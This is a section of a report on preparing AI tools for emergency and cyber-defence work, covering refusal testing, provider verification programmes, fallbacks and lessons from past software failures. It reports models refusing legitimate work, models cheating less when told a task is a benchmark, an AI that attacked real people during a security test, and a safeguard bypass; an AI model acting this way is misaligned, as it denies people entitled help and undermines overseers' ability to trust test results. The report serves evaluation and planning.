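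Testing with single questions misses some failures that appear only in longer work. A filter may read the whole conversation, so it can block the tenth step even if the first nine went well. Weidener and colleagues cite a trial in which three of six leading models refused every task when running protein-design software as agents. The test should therefore include a few complete jobs, from the first alert to the finished report.

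A test should also record what people do after a refusal. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16 of them about refusals in mental health support. They concluded that whether a refusal harms or helps users depends partly on what they expected, how the model worded the refusal, and whether it pointed them to useful help elsewhere. The participants were users and clinicians, not emergency staff, but an emergency office can easily record whether an officer reworded the request, switched tools or gave up, and how many minutes that took.

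The scorer should give each attempt one of these outcomes:

| Outcome | What identifies it |
|---|---|
| Full answer | The response covers the whole task; an expert then checks separately whether it is right |
| Partial answer | The response stops early, leaves out a requested item or gives only general advice |
| Refusal | The model declines or deflects in its own words |
| Safeguard block | The provider's record shows a filter stopped the exchange, even if the screen is blank |
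| Weaker model | The record names a different model from the one requested |
| Local block | The organization's own software stopped the request before it reached the model |
| Technical failure | The request timed out or met an overloaded server |

Counting partial answers and local blocks together hides how to fix them, because a clearer question may fix a partial answer but won't remove a local block. The definitions also have to stay the same throughout. Weidener and colleagues, for example, define their main refusal measure in one place as flat refusals plus empty or irrelevant answers, and in another as flat refusals plus deflections.

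A program can do the first round of scoring if people check a sample. For their harmful controls, Weidener and colleagues used a phrase search that looked only for strong refusals in the first 600 characters of each answer. On 150 answers, it agreed with a panel of three AI judges 97.3% of the time and produced no false alarms. The phrase search in the student competition study agreed with human readers only 80% of the time. AI judges may be easier to match than people, but not counting mere warnings as refusals probably helped.

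The test also needs control requests that the model should refuse, because otherwise a model with no safeguards will get the best score. Which requests count as controls depends on the user. Marshall and colleagues divide their 542 questions into 249 that a model should refuse to almost everyone, 149 that it should answer only for verified scientists, and 144 that it should answer for anybody. For a public health laboratory with approved access, the 149 questions would count as legitimate requests instead of controls.

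An emergency office should not write its own dangerous requests, partly because a sudden burst of them from its account might trigger the provider's monitoring and cause the office to lose its access. It can instead use published results for the same model, or ask the provider or a specialist tester to run the controls.

### When a model suspects a test

All of this assumes that the model will behave in an incident as it did in the test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), summarizes the research.

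How a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its refusals is unknown. The closest evidence concerns cheating. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic publishes figures on how often its models suspect a test but little on how much that suspicion changes their behaviour.

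A model that suspects it is in a safety test might refuse more often than it would in a real incident, which would make the tool look worse than it is. If it takes the request for a harmless exercise, it might help more freely, and the organization would discover the refusals only in the emergency. A separate filter that only classifies text seems less likely to treat a test differently from a real incident, so this problem probably affects refusals more than safeguard blocks.

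An organization can easily check for this by running the same requests with and without a line saying they are part of an exercise. It can also compare the test with everyday use. If the tool refuses one in ten of analysts' routine malware requests but none of the test requests, something about the test is unrealistic. Made-up company names and placeholder addresses are likely causes.

Exercise staff often label every message "exercise" so that nobody mistakes it for a real one. People still need that label, but organizers who are measuring refusals should remove it from what the model receives. They must also make sure that the tool cannot send a real alert or change a real system. Telling a model that it is in a test would not remove that danger. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an Anthropic model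 attacked real people during a security test. In replays, the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation.

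## Arranging access and a fallback in advance

Hugging Face had to find a replacement model, GLM-5.2, in the middle of its investigation. Relief agencies have long faced the same problem with food and tarpaulins, and some have tried to calculate the value of arranging these supplies beforehand. Auditors have described contracts that seemed sound but failed when the disaster came.

### What stockpiles and advance contracts achieve

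The World Food Programme (WFP), the United Nations' food aid agency, has studied the return on its own preparations. *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (Meyer, Calo and Sen, 2026) analysed 19 of them, including food stores in Malawi and Cuba and an early warning system in Afghanistan. It estimates that each dollar spent saves $3.40 in response costs and that the preparations speed up a response by 25 days on average.

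Each calculation starts from an emergency for which WFP had prepared. The researchers subtract what the response cost from what they think it would have cost without the preparation, then adjust the saving to the size of an average severe disaster in that country. Records from the past 25 years supply the number of such disasters to expect each year. In simplified form:

expected saving per year = saving per severe disaster × severe disasters per year × share of the preparation's effect that remains

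The last term accounts for preparations becoming less effective over time. The researchers add up a preparation's savings over its lifetime, discount future money, and divide by the cost of setting it up and maintaining it.

This formula leaves out time. Storing food near likely disaster areas returned only $1.30 per dollar, the lowest of any type of national preparation for which a return was calculated, but it saved 65 days per emergency, more than any other type. An agency that looked only at money would have ranked food stores last. The same could happen to an AI fallback for a poison centre, because saving a patient a few minutes hardly shows up in a budget.

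The averages probably overstate the benefits of preparation. WFP was assessing its own work, and it chose the 19 activities from a list of 60 partly because they had usable data and a realistic comparison. Experts estimated the cost of the hypothetical response used for comparison. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge the small, non-random sample, although they think leaving out armed conflict made their estimates conservative. They also treat the rise from 14 days saved in a 2017 study to 25 days as progress. But the two studies covered different activities and averaged them differently, so the rise may be partly due to these differences.

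Cheap preparations may save more than they cost. BCG's *The Big Payback of Emergency Preparedness*, by the consultants who worked on the first of these studies in 2015, describes a three-day course in Madagascar on communications technology for emergencies. It cost $19,700, and the consultants expected it to save $59,300 and four days, provided the trained staff stayed. The 49 investments in the 2015 study cost $5.6 million in total and were forecast to save $12 million.

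Stocks also spoil. In Peshawar, Pakistan, the agencies spent $1.5 million on raising a warehouse above flood level and adding storage. BCG estimated that losing less food and covering material would save $100,000 a year, even without a major flood. Warehouse managers limit waste by sending out the oldest food first and replacing it. An AI fallback also becomes less reliable over time, as passwords expire, providers retire models and the one engineer who understood the setup leaves. Just as warehouses rotate their stock, a team can use the fallback for some routine work every month.

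Under an advance contract, a supplier promises to deliver later, so the buyer doesn't have to store supplies. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how such contracts performed in three hurricanes and the California wildfires of 2017. According to GAO's *2017 Disaster Contracting* (2018), FEMA and the US Army Corps of Engineers relied heavily on these contracts, committing about $4.5 billion through them, but some failed in instructive ways.

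FEMA had contracts with three small businesses for tarpaulins to cover damaged roofs. The contracts mentioned delivery of up to 150,000 within 96 hours in an emergency, but GAO found that the deadline was not binding because FEMA did not expect the businesses to keep tarpaulins in stock. FEMA signed new contracts after the hurricanes, but neither new supplier provided what it needed. The companies that supplied meals had reached capacity after Hurricane Harvey, so FEMA had to look for others after Hurricane Maria. A contract for telephone and data services for deployed staff expired in June 2014, and its replacement did not begin until the following January. FEMA could not explain the gap to the auditors because staff had left and the records were incomplete. It has since carried out all nine of GAO's recommendations, and now tells contracting officers in its guidance to try advance contracts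 first.

Local governments have had similar experiences with debris removal. GAO's *Disaster Contracting* (2026) draws on interviews with officials from 16 state, local and tribal governments, six of which had signed advance contracts. One contractor started within 48 hours of a disaster. But officials from four of the six reported trouble with contractors' capacity, and after Hurricane Helene one state lost contractors to a neighbour that offered more money. Officials who had the contracts still thought them worthwhile. Three of the ten governments without them said they could not pay a base fee for a service they might never use. GAO did not pick the 16 governments at random, so these counts cannot show how common each problem is.

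Anyone buying emergency access to AI should ask the supplier how much capacity it must deliver, how soon, and whether that commitment still holds when all its other customers want extra capacity too.

### Verification programmes for hosted models

Verification programmes are the closest thing AI providers offer to an advance contract. The provider checks who a customer is and then relaxes some of its cybersecurity safeguards for that customer. The version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* that took effect in October 2026 has three tiers.

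| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, security operations | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks that test an organization's defences | Organizations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, for up to 25 users | None |

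Most emergency teams would need only Defense Access. Vetting that takes two days is quick, but still slow for an emergency, since the whole Hugging Face analysis took only about four days, including failed attempts. Applicants who choose the wrong account cannot correct the application after submitting it.

After approval, most business customers still have to switch the access on. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator must assign it to a group of users, and on the developer platform, to a workspace other than the default one. On the smaller Team plan, it starts automatically. Anthropic also treats a company's Claude account and its developer account as separate organizations, and approval for one does not carry over to the other. A hospital could pass a test in the chat app and then find that its automated log-reading program had never had approval.

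Software usually identifies itself to a provider with an API key, a long secret code. Until December 15, 2026, Defense Access accepts only keys that expire within seven days, so the key in an emergency script that nobody has touched for a month will have expired. From that date, it accepts no API keys, and users must sign in by a method that fake websites cannot intercept. A tool that worked the day before could therefore fail even if the staff, contract and model stay the same. Anthropic recommends that customers move to a system in which software proves its identity with short-lived credentials.

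Anthropic warns that approved customers may still meet refusals and filter blocks on permitted work. The programme's list includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable. The programme does not change the biology safeguards, so it does not help a laboratory investigating an outbreak. A forensic firm that wants to use its access on behalf of clients needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. A town that plans to rely on such a firm should ask whether it has this approval.

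OpenAI's programme has changed several times in one year. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced it as a pilot in February. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April that, after some partners had run into refusals, the company was adding tiers and a more permissive model. The programme is now called Daybreak. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that its current tiers, Blue and Red, began in August. Blue is for defensive work, while Red adds authorized attacks and specialized models and requires separate approval.

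Approved teams may still face refusals, depending on which model they use. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue customers on GPT-6 Sol but keeps standard safeguards for them on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a Blue team that upgrades may see refusals return. The access is also off by default. An administrator has to enable it, and in some products the user must then turn on a switch before each request. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval. OpenAI will also remove one older specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from its developer platform on February 1, 2027.

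An ordinary reply from the model proves very little about any of these settings. OpenAI warns users of one model, GPT-6.1 Terra, that such a reply does not confirm that Daybreak is on. Only a request that the standard safeguards would block can show whether it is. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* therefore recommends a harmless, authorized check on the exact account, project and model that the team will use. If the model refuses, the cause could be a wrong setting, an old key or a request that the rules still forbid, so the team needs time to find out which.

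People with individual accounts also risk being locked out. They must have a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Someone who has lost every way of signing in can start recovery with a saved code, but then has to wait 48 hours, and OpenAI's support staff cannot shorten the wait. Organizations follow a different procedure, so this mostly affects independent specialists and small charities that depend on such a specialist.

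OpenAI has also removed access by mistake. It admits that a fault in its verification process caused some individual Blue users to lose their approval, and it asked them to apply again without guaranteeing that they would be approved. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a post on the company's forum, one user describes losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. This is one person's account, but OpenAI's admission makes the initial loss of access plausible.

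These rules belong in a drill because a signed approval can hide every one of the faults below.

| Rule | How it could stop a team | What to try in a drill |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days | The team applies only after its first refusal | Use the account as it stands, and count a pending application as a failure |
| An administrator must switch access on | The only administrator is asleep or on leave | Have the night-shift officer send the request |
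| Anthropic ends API keys for Defense Access on December 15, 2026 | The emergency software can no longer sign in | Run that software, and not only the chat app, after the change |
| OpenAI imposes a 48-hour wait for account recovery | The specialist's only key is in the flooded office | Sign in with the spare key from another building |
| Daybreak Blue leaves standard safeguards on the newest models | A software update moves the team to one of them | Record the model's name and repeat the check after each update |
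| Both providers still block some approved work | The model rejects the real attack log | Send old attack material, then practise the switch to the fallback |

### The suspension of June 2026

A customer can do all of this correctly and still lose access to the tool. Anthropic released two closely related models on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Three days later, the US government placed both under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

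The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws, not because of anything a customer had done. Anthropic tested the method and concluded that weaker models could find the same flaws. On June 26 it regained permission to offer Mythos 5 to some US organizations, and on June 30 the government lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1 and was due to return later to the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

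The model also behaved differently when it returned. Anthropic had trained a new filter that stopped the reported method more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that the filter would flag more harmless requests during routine coding. So any refusal test from before the suspension was out of date.

More than 100 technology and security executives asked the government to lift the ban, complaining in a letter that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). The article describes lost time for experiments and for finding flaws, but nobody in it reports a failed incident response. That is unsurprising, because the public had been using Fable 5 for only three days and few organizations could have come to depend on it, whereas a similar order today would do more damage.

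One suspension is not enough to estimate how often suspensions happen. It does show that vetting offers no protection, because the carefully chosen Mythos partners lost access along with everyone else. The order named two models, so a team whose software could switch to an older Claude model or another company's model could have kept working. A broader order might cover several American companies at once, leaving the team with only a foreign model or one already on its own machines.

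### Five ways to keep working

Cisco sells security products, and its threat research group, Cisco Talos, has published an opinion piece on the alternatives. The group argues that security teams should control their own safeguards and keep a model that will not refuse them. The piece contains no measurements, but it usefully lists the options and their drawbacks. The comparison below draws on that list and adds manual work as another option.

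| Option | Capability | Cost | Privacy | Safeguards | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified hosted access | Usually the strongest models | Low to start, then by use | Data goes to the provider, which may have to keep it | Relaxed, but the provider decides | Approvals, keys and settings change |
| Self-hosted open-weight model | Limited by the model and the hardware | High at the start | Data can stay in the building | The organization sets them, though the model may still refuse | Hardware, updates and specialist staff |
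| Rented dedicated capacity | The customer's choice of open model | Payment for reserved machines, even idle ones | Depends on the contract | Can avoid the provider's filters | The provider runs the hardware |
| Shared sector facility | Potentially high, if members pay for it | Divided among members | Members must trust the operator | Members agree on them | Central staff, plus governance |
| Manual work | Depends on skill, and is slow on large logs | Wages and training | Data can stay in the building | None to block the work | Regular practice |

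Cisco Talos notes that dedicated machines for rent are often in short supply, and that a customer who falls back on shared ones may meet the same filters as before. A reservation would give little assurance, like FEMA's 96-hour clause, unless it obliged the supplier to keep machines free. An attack on a whole sector could overwhelm a shared facility, as happened to the debris contractors, because every member would turn to it at once. Talos calls this option speculative.

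A sector body can also help its members use hosted models. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) announced a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies with cybersecurity. The pilot gives an initial group of public and water-system staff both access and training. This spreads expertise without requiring anyone to buy processors, but every participant still depends on OpenAI.

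The case for hosted access is strong, particularly for small organizations. A water utility with two computer specialists could not run a leading model, and its staff would probably forget how to start a less capable one bought only for emergencies. Daily use of a hosted tool keeps passwords, skills and data connections in working order. Refusals are the main weakness of hosted tools for cyber defence, but verification reduces them. The price may also be low, since OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidized access and support and is prioritizing groups that include utilities and local governments. It expects customers to use this up within six months of September 2026, so a utility should budget for the full price afterwards.

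Safety is another reason to use a hosted model. An intruder who takes over a hospital's network might also take over a lightly restricted model running on it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can at least watch for misuse and cut off the intruder's access. A security product built around a hosted model reduces the danger further. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that return only a specific result, such as a software repair, and don't let the user send the model other requests. This restriction also prevents investigators from asking the model unexpected questions.

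The best argument for self-hosting is control over change. A model file on the organization's own machine stays the same until somebody replaces it, so last spring's test results are still informative today. No export order, lapsed approval or new filter can take the model away. Offline use and privacy are further advantages. Talos adds that open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that once justified accepting a provider's restrictions. If so, an organization with good engineers and sensitive data gives up little by hosting its own model.

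Talos overstates how easily self-hosting gets rid of refusals. It names GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as models with far fewer restrictions, yet Kimi K2.6 refused most of the harmless protein requests in the study by Weidener and colleagues. A security team might get far fewer refusals, but it would have to test the model with its own requests. Talos also says the hardware can take months to obtain. The machine needs its own protected part of the network, because the attack it was bought for might otherwise encrypt or disconnect it.

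Combining a hosted model with one the team controls avoids the worst drawbacks of each. Talos describes a gateway, a program that sends requests to a hosted model, detects refusals and passes the refused requests to a smaller model under the team's control. The gateway must recognize every form of refusal, including a blank answer, and the two models may interpret the same request differently.

The most important quality of a fallback is that it fails for different reasons from the first tool. A second account with the same provider helps if an employee loses a key, but not if the provider goes down. Another company's hosted model helps if the provider goes down, but not if a cut cable takes the organisation offline. For a small town, a second provider and a practised manual procedure may be enough. A bank or large hospital that expects to handle attack code and customer data has more reason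 to pay for its own model or for rented machines.

### What a tested fallback is worth

The WFP formula can be adapted to this decision. Suppose an organization has a 20% chance each year of an incident in which it needs its AI tool. The hosted tool has a 30% chance of failing when that happens, through a refusal, an outage or lost access, and the resulting delay costs $2 million. The expected loss is then

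0.20 × 0.30 × $2,000,000 = $120,000 a year.

A fallback that works half the time prevents half of this loss, so it is worth $60,000 a year. If testing and repairs raise its reliability to 90%, it is worth $108,000 a year, so they pay for themselves if they cost less than the additional $48,000. They can also make a fallback worth buying when it otherwise wouldn't be. A fallback that costs $80,000 a year loses money at 50% reliability but saves money at 90%.

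All the inputs are invented for illustration. No measurement supports the 30%, because published refusal rates count single requests, and a team that is refused once may reword the question. The calculation also assumes that there is at most one incident a year, that a working fallback prevents the whole loss, and that the fallback is equally likely to fail whatever stopped the hosted tool. It leaves out any everyday use of the fallback. Changing one assumption at a time gives quite different answers.

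| Assumption | Fallback works 50% of the time | Fallback works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $60,000 | $108,000 |
| The hosted tool fails in only 5% of incidents | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Switching takes so long that the fallback prevents only half the loss | $30,000 | $54,000 |
| A third of hosted failures disable the fallback too | $40,000 | $72,000 |

Reliability also declines over time, which WFP's formula accounts for. If the organization tests once and reliability then falls steadily from 90% to 50% over the year, it averages 70% and the fallback is worth $84,000, which is $24,000 less than if reliability had stayed at 90%. More frequent tests would recover part of that loss.

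A certain loss of $120,000 and a 6% chance of losing $2 million have the same expected value, but a charity that could not survive the larger loss should pay more for a fallback than this calculation suggests. So should any service whose delays cause deaths. For a small office with $200,000 at stake and the other figures unchanged, the 90% fallback is worth $10,800 a year, which might pay for a second hosted account and a few practice sessions but not for a rack of processors.

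## After-action reports on emergency software that failed in use

Nobody has measured how often AI tools fail in real incidents. Inquiries into past disasters cannot supply that rate, but they describe in detail how a tool can work and still fail to help its users. The main cases here involve a platform for sending evacuation alerts, a missile warning system and a security program. All are ordinary software, and refusals played no part in these cases. But like these programs, an AI tool depends on access, surrounding software, staff and a decision-maker.

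### Los Angeles County, January 2025

The Palisades and Eaton fires, which broke out on January 7, 2025, killed 31 people and destroyed more than 16,000 structures. Los Angeles County hired the consulting firm McChrystal Group to review its alerts and evacuations. In its *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025), the firm found no single point of failure. It blamed unclear authority and procedures, and a shortage of staff and equipment.

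Los Angeles County had just changed its alerting software. The new system, Genasys ALERT, lets an officer write a message, choose an area on a map and make the phones there sound an alarm. Messages go through FEMA's Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which passes alerts from public agencies to phone companies and broadcasters. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, used records of past alerts to reconstruct the switch. The county sent its first test alert on November 18, 2024, and began using the system about three weeks later. When the county last changed suppliers, in 2017, its emergency director asked for a five-month overlap.

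Other counties took about a year to make the same switch. Riverside County sent each real alert through its old system and then simulated it on Genasys until staff were comfortable. During Monterey County's long trial, the software blocked officials from sending an alert, and Genasys fixed the fault within days. Los Angeles, however, had already used the system successfully once under real conditions, to order evacuations in Malibu during a smaller fire in December.

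Only four staff members had training on Genasys, the county's alert software, when the January fires began, according to the Associated Press's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025). One of them sent every county alert for three fires between 7 p.m. on January 7 and 7 a.m. the next day, and had never used the software to send an alert in an emergency before. The director of the emergency office insisted that everyone who used it had training. Even if so, a training record does not show that someone can handle the alerts for three fires alone at night.

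Most of the delay in sending alerts during the Palisades fire came from people relaying messages. Fire and sheriff's commanders chose the areas to evacuate and told a county emergency officer at the command post. That officer phoned or texted a colleague in the emergency operations centre, who updated the system and sent the alert. The Associated Press reports that this took 20 to 30 minutes, compared with 30 to 60 under the old system. According to the vendor's figures in Government Technology, alerts took 5½ minutes on average to reach phones, and 14 at most. A drill would have measured the relay if it was timed from the commander's request to an alert on IPAWS's test server, which reaches no real phones, but not if timing began when someone entered the alert into the system.

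The worst delay may have begun before anyone asked for an alert. In Altadena, zones east of Lake Avenue received several evacuation orders during the night, while zones to the west received their first at 3:25 a.m. Jarvie writes in *Report criticizes L.A. County wildfire response* that dispatchers had taken at least 14 reports of fire in the area by then, and that all but one of the Eaton fire's 19 deaths happened west of Lake Avenue.

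Officials have given different accounts of the delay. Scauzillo's *L.A. County vows emergency-alert overhaul after report faults evacuation delay* reports that a county supervisor asked Fire Chief Anthony Marrone at a public meeting about a 42-minute gap between 2:18 a.m., when responders saw the fire bearing down on the town, and an order after 3 a.m. Marrone answered that it was "probably too much time in retrospect". Measured to 3:25 a.m., the gap is 67 minutes, more than twice the usual relay time.

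*County of Los Angeles Fire Department Releases Independent Investigation Findings* (2026), which Marrone's department published in May, presents the conclusions of another consulting firm, Citygate. Citygate found no delay by the commanders, who had started work on new orders at 2:18, almost three hours before the main fire front crossed Lake Avenue. But the arrival of the main front is a poor measure of when residents needed to leave, because the wind was carrying embers for miles and homes west of the avenue were already burning when the order went out.

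The zone map may also have contributed to the late order, because Lake Avenue was a boundary between evacuation zones in Genasys. Inyo County had adjusted some of its own zones after noticing that the software would evacuate one side of a main street and leave the other. Los Angeles has since adopted a rule that whenever one zone gets an order, the zones next to it get a warning, according to Nicchitta (2026), in *Implementing After Action Report Recommendations*. Under that rule, zones along the west side of Lake Avenue would have had a warning as soon as those opposite had an order. Nobody has shown that the boundary caused the late order, but a short tabletop exercise with the zone map could have raised the question.

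### The alert that went to ten million people

The software itself did fail two days later. At 3:56 p.m. on January 9, an evacuation warning meant for people near the much smaller Kenneth fire went to nearly 10 million people. Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (2025) reports that the outline of the target area never reached IPAWS, probably because of a network disruption. Without an outline, the alert went to the whole county, and Genasys did not warn the operator of this.

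Staff cancelled the alert in under three minutes and sent a correction 20 minutes later. From January 10, the state's emergency office sent the county's wireless alerts on its own software, according to a letter the county sent to Congress (Los Angeles County, 2025). The county returned to Genasys on January 30, after the company had added safeguards. Genasys's software now warns operators when they are about to alert the entire county. Los Angeles therefore had a working fallback with separate staff and software, although each message sent this way had to be coordinated with the state.

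Ordinary testing would probably have missed this fault. The county had sent dozens of alerts without trouble, and Genasys could not reproduce the error afterwards. If one alert in a hundred failed this way, twenty test alerts would catch the fault only 18% of the time. A more promising method is to cause the fault on purpose, by cutting the connection halfway through a test alert and checking what the operator sees. The vendor was better placed to do that than the county. An office with an AI tool can run a similar test by feeding its software a blank or half-finished answer and checking whether anyone gets a warning.

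A test server cannot show whether phones will ring, so some counties also run live tests. Sonoma County Department of Emergency Management's *2024 Alert and Warning System Exercise After-Action Report* (2024) describes a live test in nine neighbouring evacuation zones, run with the local police and fire services. A test of that size is manageable and includes the phone networks, which in Los Angeles were affected by power cuts and poor coverage in the mountains.

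### Hawaii, January 2018

On the morning of January 13, 2018, people across Hawaii received a false alert, by phone and broadcast, telling them to take shelter from an incoming ballistic missile. The state's emergency agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction over the alert system itself. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephone networks, investigated the incident and gave these times in its *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*.

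FCC investigators found that the agency had refined its missile drill over months and regularly ran it without notice to make it more realistic. It had finished the latest checklist on January 5, and the midnight shift had completed a drill without incident a few hours before the false alert.

According to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, McGinnis's (2018) testimony to the US Senate for the FCC, the outgoing shift's supervisor decided to run another drill during the change of shifts. The day supervisor heard about it only minutes beforehand, thought it was for the outgoing shift, and was not in the room. The recorded message that opened the drill contained "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". The officer at the computer later wrote that he had believed the attack was real. He sent a live alert, and the agency had no rule requiring a second person to approve it.

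The transmission system worked as designed. Most broadcasters and all four national phone companies in Hawaii relayed the alert within seconds. The system would have passed a test of the technology alone.

The months of drills had prepared officers to send an alert quickly but not to retract one, because the checklist had no step for correcting a false alarm. A simple exercise could have exposed that gap. The organizer would tell the shift that a false alert has just gone out, then time how long they take to prepare a correction. The agency could also have asked what would happen if somebody mistook the drill for an attack. Because one person could alert the whole state, that mistake could send a false alert statewide.

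McGinnis put human error first, followed by missing procedures and safeguards, while Hawaii's own inquiry also blamed poor software design, according to NPSTC's *FCC, Hawaii Issue Reports on False Alert*. The FCC's remedies include separating the live and test parts of the program more clearly, which suggests that the design mattered. Officers under stress will sometimes mishear an instruction, and good design limits the consequences.

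Drills without notice are still worth running because they come closest to measuring what the staff on duty can do. They need a supervisor in the room and a console that cannot reach the public. Drills involving an AI agent with permission to send messages need the same safeguards, because the agent could also mistake an exercise for a real attack.

Later that year, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general recommended that FEMA require vendors to train local agencies on alerting software, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *New missile alert report urges FEMA to make changes* (2018). FEMA expected to comply by October 2019. In 2025, Garcia's office found that FEMA had still not fully set up its certification programmes for users and software providers, five years after Congress required improvements.

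### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program watches computers for signs of attack. To do this, it runs deep inside the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the company sent Windows computers a file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour. Computers that loaded it crashed and often could not restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already disabled 8.5 million machines. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

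CrowdStrike had tested parts of the process. Its *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the new type of file had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier tests and releases had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never looked for the missing value until the July file required it. An automatic checker approved that file because of a separate bug, and CrowdStrike sent it to customers everywhere without trying it on a small group first. Loading it on one ordinary Windows computer would have exposed the fault. The company has since introduced staged releases and given customers more control over them.

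The CrowdStrike outage disabled emergency services' tools that were otherwise working. Alaska's state troopers warned that many emergency call centres were not working correctly, and police in Phoenix had to dispatch officers manually. Mass General Brigham, a large hospital group in Boston, cancelled non-urgent operations and appointments. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully et al., 2025) reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, based on internet scans for services that had stopped responding. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers had not checked the results with the hospitals. Scans cannot establish the cause of each outage or count patients harmed, so the figure is best treated as a rough measure of how far the disruption spread.

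Even careful customers could do little to prevent this. Many organizations had set Falcon to run an older version so that others would find the bugs first, but that setting did not cover this kind of file. Users of hosted AI models have a similar problem when they stay on one version of a model but the provider changes the safety filter in front of it.

A hospital could test its ability to keep working through an outage by switching off every Windows computer on one ward for an hour and seeing whether nurses could still find drug charts. The same exercise would reveal a weakness in some AI fallbacks. An open-weight model on the hospital's own server doesn't depend on the AI provider, but if that server runs Windows and the same security program, one bad update can make the model and the records unavailable, along with the computers staff would use to reach them.

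### Sorting the failures

The cases involve several kinds of failure, and each calls for a different check.

| Failure | Example | A check that could expose it | The same fault with an AI tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent change of system | Los Angeles went live three weeks after its first test alert | Run the old and new systems side by side | A new model replaces the one staff practised on |
| Untrained users | Four people in Los Angeles had training on the software | Have whoever is on tonight's shift do the task | Only the day team can judge the output |
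| Unclear authority | Los Angeles policies conflicted on who orders an evacuation | Time the whole process, starting with the request from the field | Nobody knows who may approve a translated warning |
| Expired credentials | None here; the nearest case is the gap GAO found in FEMA's contract for deployed staff's telephone and data services, which expired in June 2014 | Sign in with the real emergency account | A key or approval has run out |
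| Untested update | CrowdStrike's July file | Try each change on a few machines first | A provider tightens a filter overnight |
| Drill mistaken for reality | Hawaii's live missile alert | Check that the exercise console cannot reach the public | An agent sends real messages during an exercise |
| Silent error | Genasys gave no warning of the missing target area | Break a connection on purpose and watch the screen | Software displays half an answer as if it were complete |
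| No way to correct a mistake | Hawaii's checklist had no step for a false alarm | Announce a false alert and time the correction | A wrong translation has already gone out |

One incident can belong in several rows. Los Angeles had a new system, few trained users and unclear authority, and fixing one of these problems would not have fixed the others. The Hugging Face alert that failed to reach people in time was also a kind of silent error.

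Most of these checks need no special equipment. Checks that depend on a vendor are the hardest to arrange, because a county cannot inspect the vendor's code or stage its updates. The county can ask for a test environment, advance notice of changes and a way to postpone them, preferably before it signs the contract.

### Securing a tool kept ready

An emergency tool with broad access is also useful to an attacker. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October 2026, and that the FBI blamed North Korea. Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that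 Binance's tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If so, the attackers might have found another way in without the tool, and the size of the theft is a poor measure of the danger it posed.

The case still matters for anyone who sets up a fallback. A model for investigating break-ins needs to read logs, which may contain passwords, and staff may want to give it wide permissions so that nothing blocks them in a crisis. If they leave it alone for months, an intruder could use it unnoticed. An organization can reduce the risk by letting the tool read its systems but not change them, and by raising an alarm whenever somebody uses the tool outside a drill or an incident. It could also keep the tool's account switched off until needed, but the night shift must then be able to switch it on, and drills should include that step.

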